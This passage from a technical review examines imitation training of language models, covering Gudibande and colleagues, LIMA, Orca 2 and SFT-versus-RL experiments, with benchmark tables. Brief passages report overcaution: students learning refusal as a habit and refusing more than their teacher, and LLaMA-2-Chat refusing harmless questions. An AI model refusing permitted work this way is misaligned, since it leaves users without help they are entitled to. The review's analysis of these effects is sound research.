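To explain the mismatch between ratings and scores, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the students' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompt vary, so they used the similarity between two of them as the ceiling. The last column gives the share of the gap closed on each measurement.

| Resemblance to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Share closed at 150M |
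|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Ends with a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The imitation models picked up most of ChatGPT's style but did not improve on most benchmarks. They learned its tone first, and had fully matched it by 20 million tokens of training.

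In one example, the prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE learns from the total reward of each attempt, which is very noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by adding a second network, the critic, that estimates how much reward to expect. ChatGPT gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and its answer was mostly correct. As the argument about missing knowledge predicts, the imitation model used the same format but got the content wrong. It stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic at all, and the rest of its list was no better. A reader who doesn't know the field would have little reason to prefer either answer.

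Imitating a teacher's style can make a model less toxic. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model into abusive text, the students became less toxic as they saw more imitation data, because they learned to decline the way ChatGPT does. Wang and colleagues found the same effect on another test, where the student became less toxic than its teacher. LLaMA 13B produced toxic text for 82.6% of their prompts, ChatGPT for 27.7%, and LLaMA trained on ShareGPT conversations for only 2.5%. They suspect that the student learned refusing as a habit and refused in more cases than ChatGPT did.

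#### Do raters reward style?

Gudibande and colleagues inferred that crowd workers without expert knowledge had mistaken a confident style for correctness. Their evidence was indirect, because the workers rated answers to different prompts from those in the benchmarks. The researchers had removed coding requests from the human test because workers couldn't assess them reliably. A model might write good emails and still answer questions about Wikipedia's contents no better than before imitation training, so the workers' ratings and the benchmark scores could both be accurate.

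Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B separately on each of a dozen datasets and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with text-davinci-003's on 805 instructions. The win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 was judging by length alone, and long answers may be more useful in a chat. But the win rates were almost no help in telling which model knew more. Training on Flan V2, a large set of academic tasks with short answers, gave the highest MMLU score of any dataset, 50.6%, and the lowest win rate, 3.2%. The model trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of the time and scored 49.3% on MMLU.

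Their figures also cast doubt on Alpaca's tie with text-davinci-003. A LLaMA 7B student trained on Alpaca's data won only 21.4% of comparisons with that model. The developers' own test used different prompts and a different judge, and GPT-4's tendency to favor longer answers would count against Alpaca, whose training answers averaged 65 tokens, compared with 358 for ShareGPT's. Even so, a tie that depends this much on the prompts and judge is weak evidence of equal ability.

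### How far the conclusion reaches

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues wrote that only "an unwieldy amount of imitation data" or a better base model could close the capability gap between open and closed models. A year later, they wrote that more imitation data alone could not close it. Several features of the experiment make both statements hard to generalise.

LLaMA 13B was pretrained on a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the 150 million in the largest imitation run. The imitation models were also trained on each example only once, and Gekhman and colleagues later showed that a model needs several passes to learn facts it doesn't know. With so little training, one would expect flat scores on factual questions, so the experiment can't show whether broad imitation would fail with much more training. Gudibande and colleagues also noted how small the imitation dataset was compared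 with the pretraining data, and thought that matching ChatGPT would require a dataset closer to that scale.

The comparison between small and large amounts of data has another weakness, because part of the decline with more data could come from larger adjustments to the student. The researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from zero to its full value over the first 1,000 steps, or about 65 million tokens at 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens per step. Unless they changed this schedule for the smaller runs, those runs ended before the learning rate reached its full value.

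Some of the drops in score may not reflect lost knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with a short answer, and ShareGPT-Mix taught the students to write paragraphs. Although the prompt asked for one or two words, Gudibande and colleagues attributed the declines to tension between conversational training and the format of the benchmarks. Format may also explain part of the success of local imitation. Those students had trained on 6,000 questions with very short answers, so they learned the format as well as any facts, and nobody measured how much each contributed.

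The ten seeds for the local questions also came from the benchmark's validation set, and one of them, about who sang "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?" in *High Society*, appears again as a worked example in the test prompt. Ten questions can't account for a gain of five to seven points, but ChatGPT might have reproduced other benchmark questions when asked for similar ones. The researchers describe removing duplicates only within the synthetic set, though they did remove crowd workers' prompts that were close to the training data.

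They also raised the possibility that ChatGPT had seen some benchmark questions in training. In that case its score was too high, and the students had closed more of the gap than their shares showed. If ChatGPT's true score were 27, for example, the 13B student with local data would have closed the whole gap, though the negative shares would still be negative.

#### A conflicting result

Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, LLaMA 13B, on a reproduction of the ShareGPT data, and most of their scores went up:

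| Test | Base | Student | ChatGPT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 4% |
| TyDi QA (reading in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 | −146% |

The gains are small compared with the remaining gap, so they don't support the claims of parity, but they do contradict the finding that broad imitation adds nothing. A difference in testing could explain the disagreement on MMLU. Wang and colleagues gave no worked examples, so the base model may have lost marks because it had not been shown how to respond, whereas Gudibande and colleagues gave five. This doesn't explain the disagreement on GSM8K, where both groups gave worked examples and only one saw a gain. The datasets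 and the training also differed, and neither group isolated the cause.

The loss on TyDi QA is the clearest case in these experiments of damage outside the imitated domain. The score fell by 12.7 points, and by 25.2 points with a 65B base model. The share looks extreme because the base model was only 8.7 points behind ChatGPT, but the 12.7-point fall is large in itself. Wang and colleagues attribute it to forgetting, since most of their datasets contained little text in other languages. They avoided this loss in the 13B model by mixing ShareGPT and two other machine-written datasets with human-written ones. That student scored 45.6 on TyDi QA, slightly above its base, and 40.5 on GSM8K.

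Individual datasets improved specific skills. About 20,000 programming answers from text-davinci-003 raised HumanEval from 28.6 to 34.2 and lowered GSM8K by a point. Human-written worked solutions raised GSM8K to 40.0 and lowered HumanEval to 23.7. Wang and colleagues concluded that imitation can produce significant improvements if the data covers a wide enough range of skills. This is a more hopeful reading of the contrast between local and broad imitation, because it suggests a developer could build broad ability by combining many local imitations. But their full mixture helped less as the base model improved, adding 13.3 points on MMLU to LLaMA 7B, 7.0 to the 13B model, 3.1 to the 30B and 0.5 to the 65B.

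### Orca: explanations as training data

Researchers at Microsoft agreed that students were learning style without reasoning, and thought this was partly because short answers don't show how the teacher reached them. To train Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA student, they added general instructions such as "think step-by-step" to questions from a large academic collection, so that the teachers' answers would include explanations. They gathered about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. According to *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024), Orca more than doubled Vicuna-13B's score on BIG-Bench Hard and scored 42% higher than it on AGIEval, a set of admission and professional exams.

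In *Orca 2*, the successor to Orca, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) argued that a small model shouldn't always copy a large one's approach, because GPT-4 may be able to answer directly where a small model needs to work in steps. One of their tasks was to arrange five shuffled sentences into a story. GPT-4 got an example wrong when asked plainly, but right when given a detailed procedure that began with identifying the theme and the causes and effects. The researchers used the detailed procedure to obtain the answer, then replaced it in the training example with a generic instruction, so the student had to learn to choose the procedure as well as carry it out. They called this prompt erasing.

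The researchers trained LLaMA-2 in three stages, with one pass through the academic collection with its original answers, three through the 5 million ChatGPT answers, and four through 1.8 million GPT-4 answers, of which 817,000 were new. The new data included training questions from some of the benchmarks. The researchers listed those benchmarks, so we can compare tests inside and outside the imitated domain. LLaMA-2-Chat in the table is Meta's chat version of the same base model.

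| Test | Training questions used? | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | Orca 2 13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | Yes | 61.2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 93.3 |
| RACE (English reading exams) | Yes | 62.7 | 82.9 | 67.9 | 83.1 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | Yes | 40.7 | 58.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | 25.1 | 59.1 | 79.4 | 85.5 |
| CRASS ("what if" questions) | No | 61.3 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 94.5 |
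| MMLU (57 subjects) | No | 49.1 | 57.7 | 68.9 | 80.6 |

On the four tests with training questions, Orca 2 closed 56% to 99% of the gap between LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-4. It did similarly well on CRASS, at 77%, but closed only 27% of the gap on MMLU, the test that depends most on knowledge. Mitra and colleagues wrote that such training improves a small model's reasoning without expanding its knowledge, and they recommended supplying the facts in the prompt.

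These comparisons probably overstate the method's benefit, because they use LLaMA-2-Chat rather than the base model, and LLaMA-2-Chat sometimes refused harmless questions, which lowered its scores. Wang and colleagues had tested LLaMA-2 13B without chat training, and it scored 52.0 on MMLU. Against that score, Orca 2's gain is 5.7 points instead of 8.6. On BIG-Bench Hard, another test outside the training data, the plain model scored 48.9 with three worked examples in the prompt, and Orca 2 scored 50.2 with none. The two groups used different procedures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that on unfamiliar reasoning tasks Orca 2 had mainly learned to do without examples what its base model could already do with them. Mitra and colleagues' observation that Orca 2 benefits less than other models from worked examples is consistent with this.

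The results also don't prove that explanations made the difference. Counting repeated passes, Orca 2's two later stages of training used more than 200 times as many answers as ShareGPT-Mix contained, and many came from a stronger teacher. A fair test would keep the questions and the amount of training the same and vary only whether the answers include explanations.

Orca 2 also showed the opposite mismatch between ratings and benchmark scores. It beat LLaMA-2-Chat on every benchmark in the table, but in a test of two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4, it averaged 6.15 out of 10 to LLaMA-2-Chat's 6.64. Its training data contained no conversations. Depending on what the training data covers, a model can therefore improve in style without improving in ability, or the reverse.

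### LIMA: how much does fine-tuning teach?

In the same month as the first Berkeley paper, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Meta and several universities, made a more general claim about fine-tuning in *LIMA*. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a few good examples should be enough for this later training.

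"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. 750 came from online forums and how-to articles, the researchers wrote 200 themselves, and 50 came from an academic collection. The prompts were diverse, and the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. LIMA is not an imitation model, because none of its data came from a stronger model, but it shows how much of an imitation model's apparent success can be achieved without training on a stronger model's outputs.

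Crowd workers compared LIMA with other systems on 300 prompts. They rated its answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer it to a 65B version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples. With a 7B model, the researchers found that up to 16 times more data from one forum did not improve ratings, while filtering the answers for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. After they added 30 example conversations to the 1,000 training examples, the proportion of excellent replies in extended chats rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They argued that so few examples could hardly have taught the model to converse, so it must already have had the ability.

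These results are persuasive evidence about conversation, but as evidence about knowledge and abilities in general they have the problem that Gudibande and colleagues had just exposed, because they are all ratings of answers.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then gave both the GSM8K test. The LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K-trained copy got 46.5%. GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA paper's instructions, preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answer on 84.4% of the questions and the other copy's on 0.24%.

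This experiment tests raters directly, which the 2023 experiments did not, because the same answers were both marked for correctness and rated. On at least 31.8% of the questions, the mathematics-trained copy must have been right and the LIMA-trained copy wrong. GPT-4o chose the LIMA-trained copy on all but 15.6% of the questions, so it must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of them. The judge was a model, not a person, and it did better on questions that require linking several facts, where it favoured the more accurate copy by 57% to 20%.

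Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. About 100 examples were enough to remove most formatting mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues would predict, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew to the full 7,500 problems. The training problems closely resembled the test problems, so this is again a success within the domain, but it shows that fine-tuning can improve more than style there.

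### What later work kept and what it limited

Later work supports the finding that models learn style quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a small amount of SFT that demonstrated only the form of an answer was enough to prepare a 1-billion-parameter model for RL, and the improvement in reasoning came from the RL. The stronger claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability is still disputed, partly because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that some supporters appeal to the small number of examples needed, some to the small number of parameters changed, and others to what prompting alone can achieve. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

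Newer students can still lose ability when they learn from another model's text. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B learned a character trait from reasoning written either by GPT-4.1 or by Qwen itself. GPT-4.1's text instilled the trait more strongly, but left the student with a lower score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Since the damage occurred even with a stronger teacher, it seems to depend more on how much the text differs from the student's own writing than on the teacher's quality. This may also explain some of the losses in 2023, when the LLaMA students copied a model from a different family.

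Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation cannot close much of the gap with the stronger model on difficult tasks such as mathematics and programming. Later work has limited this conclusion more clearly than their others. They trained weak base models on conversational answers, while student models trained since 2025 on long reasoning traces have made large gains in both subjects.

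## Experiments comparing imitation with reinforcement learning

The results so far don't show whether imitation itself causes the failures outside the imitated domain, since any training on a narrow set of tasks might cause them. Researchers can test this by training one copy of a base model on a teacher's answers to problems with checkable solutions, and another copy by reinforcement learning on the same problems. They then compare the two on tasks that neither has practised. If only the imitator does badly, narrow training can't be the whole explanation.

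### A card game with new rules

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained models on a card game and a navigation task, using both text and images, and then changed the rules. In the card game, the player gets four cards and must make 24 by combining their values, using each once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so a queen, an 8, a 4 and a 2 give 10 + 8 + 4 + 2. The test prompt gives their values as 11, 12 and 13 instead. The old sum then comes to 26, and a correct answer is 12 × (8 − 4 − 2).

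In experiments by Chu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked well under a game's original rules. Under changed rules, accuracy fell continuously as SFT went on, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026). Models switched to reinforcement learning (RL) after some SFT did better. The title of Chu and colleagues' paper, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", became a slogan, although a familiar game with a new rule is only slightly different from the training data.

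### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, changed the subject as well. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote out solutions with full reasoning, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. For RL, they used only the answers, to reward correct attempts. Scores are in per cent:

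| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
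| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but only the RL copy improved on all the other tests. The imitator's gains on other reasoning tasks came almost entirely from planning. Its average across science, healthcare and programming rose from 36.6 to 37.5, while the RL copy's rose to 46.2. The imitator's scores fell on all of the last four tests, which need little reasoning.

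Some of these losses probably reflect the form of the answers. A model that guessed whether each statement was true should be right about half the time, so a score of 2.3% on HaluEval suggests that the marking program couldn't find a usable verdict in most replies. The base model's 10.7% on multiple-choice planning questions is also suspiciously low, and if a marking problem lowered it, the gains there look too large. The imitator's losses in programming and instruction following show no obvious sign of a marking problem and may be real losses of skill.

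A second imitator learned from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. It gained much less in mathematics than the first imitator, reaching 32.3. It also lost less on the four tests that need little reasoning, averaging 29.0 compared with 21.1 for the first imitator and 45.7 for the base model. With a broader set of 232,000 examples that also covered subjects such as chemistry and business, SFT still lowered performance on the tests that need little reasoning, while RL raised it.

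Huan and colleagues found a similar split among released models. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by SFT did worse overall than the models they started from, while five of the six trained by RL did better. But seven of the nine SFT models had started from versions already trained to follow instructions, whereas the RL models had started from plain pretrained ones. The SFT models therefore had more ability to lose, which makes the controlled experiment better evidence than this comparison.

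#### What changed inside the models

Each layer of a model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers. Huan and colleagues reduced these lists to their two main directions of variation and measured how far the average position moved during training. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units under RL and 19.2 under SFT with reasoning. On the tests that need little reasoning, the distances were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2), even though the two copies' average scores differed by 32 points. The copy trained by SFT without reasoning moved 113.7 units and scored higher than the one trained by SFT with reasoning. This measure of drift therefore doesn't explain the loss of performance.

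The researchers used KL divergence to measure how much each model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On prompts that test instruction following, it was 0.019 for the RL copy and 0.283 for the imitator trained without reasoning.

One prompt asked for an email to a boss announcing a resignation, with a title in double angle brackets. In the RL copy's reply, 14 tokens ranked differently than they did under the base model, including "formally" and an opening bracket. In the reply from the imitator trained with reasoning, 158 tokens changed rank, including many instances of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Longer replies contain more tokens that can change rank, so the raw counts exaggerate the contrast. Still, the imitator seems to have learned to deliberate over every request as it would over a mathematics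 problem.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argued that the training data, rather than SFT itself, caused the failure in the card game. They repeated the game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training data came from a search program that solved puzzles with one box on a 6-by-6 grid. The test puzzles renamed the four moves, enlarged the grid or added a second box.

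After SFT on bare answers, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles like those in training but none when the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4. It could still play, since it succeeded 93% of the time when Lin and colleagues gave it the new names but scored its answers by the old ones. The list of moves had been the same in every training prompt, so the model had learned to ignore it. The demonstrations were equally consistent with ignoring the list and following it, as in the brake-light example of de Haan and colleagues.

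The researchers then varied the prompts, so that each Sokoban example named the moves with four random words and the card examples gave the face cards different values. They also replaced bare answers with worked reasoning from Qwen3-8B, which they had trained by RL on each task. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in per cent. The RL model received brief SFT on worked reasoning before RL, because the base models rarely earned any reward without it.

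| Training | Cards, original rule | Face cards count 5 | Face cards count 11–13 | Five cards | Sokoban, original | Moves named 1–4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, bare answers, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT, reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 | 100 | 98 | 40 |
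| RL | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varying the prompts solved the problem of renamed moves. Lin and colleagues write that it also resolves the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but the table doesn't support this for the rule in which face cards count 11 to 13. There, varying the prompts raised the success rate of models trained on bare answers only from 6% to 7%, while training on worked reasoning raised it to 86% even without varied prompts. Values above 10 never appeared in training, so the model had to calculate with them instead of relying on familiar combinations. Llama's results followed the same pattern. Comparing SFT on bare answers with RL on written-out reasoning therefore changes both the training method and the use of reasoning at once, and in this game the reasoning mattered more.

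The results are less convincing as evidence that SFT beats RL. In Sokoban, RL rewarded the model for choosing the same move as the search program, so a good alternative move could score lower. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles after RL, which suggests the training hadn't gone well. In the card game, RL was much closer to SFT, and with five cards the Llama model trained by RL scored 37%, against 23% for the best SFT model. Lin and colleagues also selected each model's best checkpoint by its test scores, which inflates the results for every method.

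### Matching the amount of data

RL usually gives a model far more material to learn from. The settings Huan and colleagues reported imply that the copy trained with RL made roughly 1.1 million attempts, 16 each time it was given a problem, while the copy trained by imitation saw about 70,000 worked solutions, counting repeats.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to remove this advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and evaluated it on five mathematics tests and twelve general ones, in areas such as science, healthcare, planning and everyday physics. RL, with eight attempts per problem, raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on correct solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B raised the mathematics average almost as much, to 50.3, but the general average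 only to 34.9.

This imitator had seen one solution per problem. Hou and colleagues compared four ways of making the SFT data match what RL had used:

- About 10,000 examples contain one correct solution for each problem that the model solved at least once during RL.
- About 15,600 contain one for each problem that the model writing the solutions could solve within 128 tries.
- About 39,000 contain as many correct solutions to each problem as RL produced.
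- About 138,000 add wrong attempts, so that the total equals the number of attempts in RL.

The smallest set led to better general scores than the set of 15,600. Hou and colleagues suggest that solutions to problems the model never solved in RL may do harm, which would fit the argument that a student learns to bluff when its teacher uses knowledge the student lacks. The 39,000 correct solutions brought general performance close to RL's, and the largest set matched it. Several passes through a smaller set, using similar computation, didn't work as well.

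The largest set worked even though 71% of its solutions ended in a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of these. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with correct ones didn't help, as the general average went from 43.7 to 43.4.

#### The source of the solutions

These gains depended on which model wrote the solutions. Hou and colleagues used solutions from Qwen3-14B and from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained by RL. The table shows the resulting general averages. The base model averaged 33.8, and RL reached 43.8.

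| Source of the solutions | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained copy of the student | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture took 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained copy in the smaller set and 90% in the larger one. With Qwen3-14B as the only teacher, using nearly nine times as much data raised the score by less than two points. SFT matched RL only when most of the text came from a model already trained with RL. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer can skip RL. The results of Lin and colleagues don't show this either, because the worked reasoning they used also came from an RL-trained model.

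Hou and colleagues also conclude that SFT on a good mixture generalises better than RL. The evidence for this is thin, and it is safer to treat the two as tied. SFT scored 44.4 and RL 43.8, but each score comes from a single training run and has a standard error of about 0.4. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5, and the best proportion changed to half and half.

Even so, the near-tie between 43.7 and 43.8 is strong evidence that copying text need not fail outside the imitated domain. The student was trained only on solutions to mathematics problems, yet it closed 99% of the gap with its RL-trained teacher on twelve general tests. But both models came from the same base model, so they started with the same knowledge and similar ways of writing, which a developer copying a rival's model can't rely on.

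#### Lost ability or unreadable answers?

Much of the difference between SFT and RL came from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question, and its variant MMLU-Pro+. On MMLU-Pro, the student of Qwen3-14B scored 1.1 and the RL model 45.7. Guessing would score about 10, so a model that had only lost its knowledge should have done better. The student probably gave many answers in a form that the test software couldn't read, although Hou and colleagues didn't check this. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the same student scored 27.3, up from 22.7 for the base model.

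Leaving out the two MMLU-Pro tests changes the comparison a good deal:

| General tests | Base | SFT on Qwen3-14B | SFT on RL-trained copy | SFT on 70/30 mixture | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 9.2 | 1.1 | 19.4 | 21.3 | 45.7 |
| MMLU-Pro+ | 21.0 | 0.8 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 31.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 33.8 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 43.8 |
| Average of the other ten | 37.5 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 44.7 |

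On the other ten tests, imitating Qwen3-14B produced 59% as much gain as RL, compared with 11% on all twelve. The mixture nearly matched RL with only about 15,000 examples. The benefit of larger datasets might therefore come partly from learning to answer MMLU-Pro in the expected form, but Hou and colleagues give only averages for those datasets.

RL's apparent generalisation from mathematics may also come partly from learning to finish with a readable answer, rather than from better reasoning. The base model scored no better than guessing on MMLU-Pro, yet solved 88.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so it too may have been more capable than its MMLU-Pro score suggests. Almost nine tenths of RL's gain on general tests came from the two MMLU-Pro tests, ACPBench and BIG-Bench Hard. On the remaining eight tests, the RL model still led, averaging 44.3 against 42.6 for the base model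 and 41.2 for the student of Qwen3-14B. Qwen models may also have seen some test questions in pretraining.

A developer needs to know whether the student model lost knowledge or gave unreadable answers, because a few examples in the expected format might fix the answers, whereas lost knowledge would need more training. Researchers could tell which by having a person or another model read the replies, or by grading the option to which the student assigns the highest probability.

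#### Rare methods and a theorem

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more ways of solving problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution and found 138 methods, such as factoring and parity arguments, including a few common ones and many rare ones. The attempts made during RL covered 137 of them. A dataset with eight solutions per problem from the RL-trained copy covered 132, and one with a single solution per problem covered 101.

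One experiment tested whether rare methods matter by training a model only on solutions that used the common ones. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. A model trained on ordinary data from the RL-trained copy used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. The first model used rare methods only 17% less often, but it had 63% fewer correct answers with them. The models must have differed in something besides their choice of method, and on this test that could again be the readability of their answers.

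They also proved a theorem about a simple transformer with one attention layer. Each type of question has K correct methods, and each method has its own clue in the question. Pretraining has already taught the model which method goes with which clue, so further training only changes how much attention the model gives to each clue. In the SFT data, one method is common and the rest are rare. The RL reward is the total probability of all correct answers, so it is the same whichever correct method the model uses.

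Training questions contain many clues, and any of the methods will do. After one large training step, both SFT and RL bring the chance of a wrong answer on these questions down to at most log(K)/K. The out-of-distribution questions contain only one clue, so only one method works. On these questions:

- After RL, the error is at most of order 1/K³, whichever method the question needs.
- After SFT, the same holds if the method makes up at least 1/log(K) of the training solutions.
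- After SFT, accuracy is at most one half if the method makes up 1/K of them or less.

With 100 methods, and ignoring constants, the two thresholds are about 22% and 1%. Suppose 60% of the training solutions to a type of problem use algebra, 25% use a diagram and 0.5% use a parity argument. The SFT model would handle a new question that needs a diagram but fail at least half the time on one that needs a parity argument, while the RL model would handle both.

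This helps explain how two models can score equally well in mathematics and differ elsewhere. It is less informative about the value of more data. At most four methods can each make up 22% of the solutions, so the guarantee for SFT covers at most four. The theorem also depends on each method's share of the data, and drawing more solutions from the same source leaves the expected shares unchanged. A larger sample can only make a rare method more likely to appear. The RL in the theorem also has an easier task than real RL because it counts every possible answer exactly, while a real model learns only from the methods it tries.

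### Where reinforcement learning does worse

In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found no general advantage for RL outside the trained subject in models that read images as well as text. They trained four of Alibaba's vision-language models on reasoning problems with pictures. The SFT data came from models in the same family that were at least as large. On five visual tests that need little reasoning, scores after SFT and RL were generally within two points of each other. The strongest base model averaged 69.3 before training, 67.4 after SFT and 67.1 after RL with a standard method called GRPO. The model lost more of its general ability when the SFT data came from a different source. Whether or not the model was told to reason made little difference to its scores.

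For weak models, imitation worked better than RL even on the trained subject, probably because these models produced too few correct attempts for RL to learn from. SFT raised the weakest model's average on four tests of visual mathematics from 30.3 to 33.0, and GRPO raised it to 31.4. With the strongest model, GRPO scored slightly higher than SFT, at 54.2 compared with 53.6. SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000. In some RL runs, the reward kept rising after accuracy on separate tests had begun to fall.

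Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not otherwise solve. One test is to give a model many tries at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. Hou and colleagues cite one group that found RL makes a model's existing solutions more reliable without extending the range of problems it can solve, and another that found RL does extend this range when the test also checks the reasoning. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites studies in which the range grew after SFT. If this holds up, a teacher's text can supply steps that the student would seldom find by trial and error, and replacing imitation with RL would remove that source of new skills.

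## Experiments that vary the training length, the data, the student and the teacher

Huan and colleagues' imitator, which improved in mathematics but got worse on tests that need little reasoning, made only about one and a half passes through its teacher's solutions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ran a similar experiment with longer training. They used the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and the same teacher, Qwen3-32B. The teacher wrote reasoning traces and answers for 20,480 mathematics problems, and they kept one correct solution to each. Each training step, or update, used 256 solutions, so one pass took 80 steps and the full run of eight passes took 640.

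### Scores that fall and then recover

After one pass, the student's results were much like those of Huan and colleagues' imitator. Its score rose from 14.7% to 44.3% on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, but only from 41.8% to 44.6% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, its score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a learning rate one fifth as high, the IFEval score fell to 40.5%, close to the imitator's.

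With eight passes, most of the losses turned out to be temporary. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Step | Passes | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | ¼ | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | ½ | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
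| 80 | 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 72.8 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

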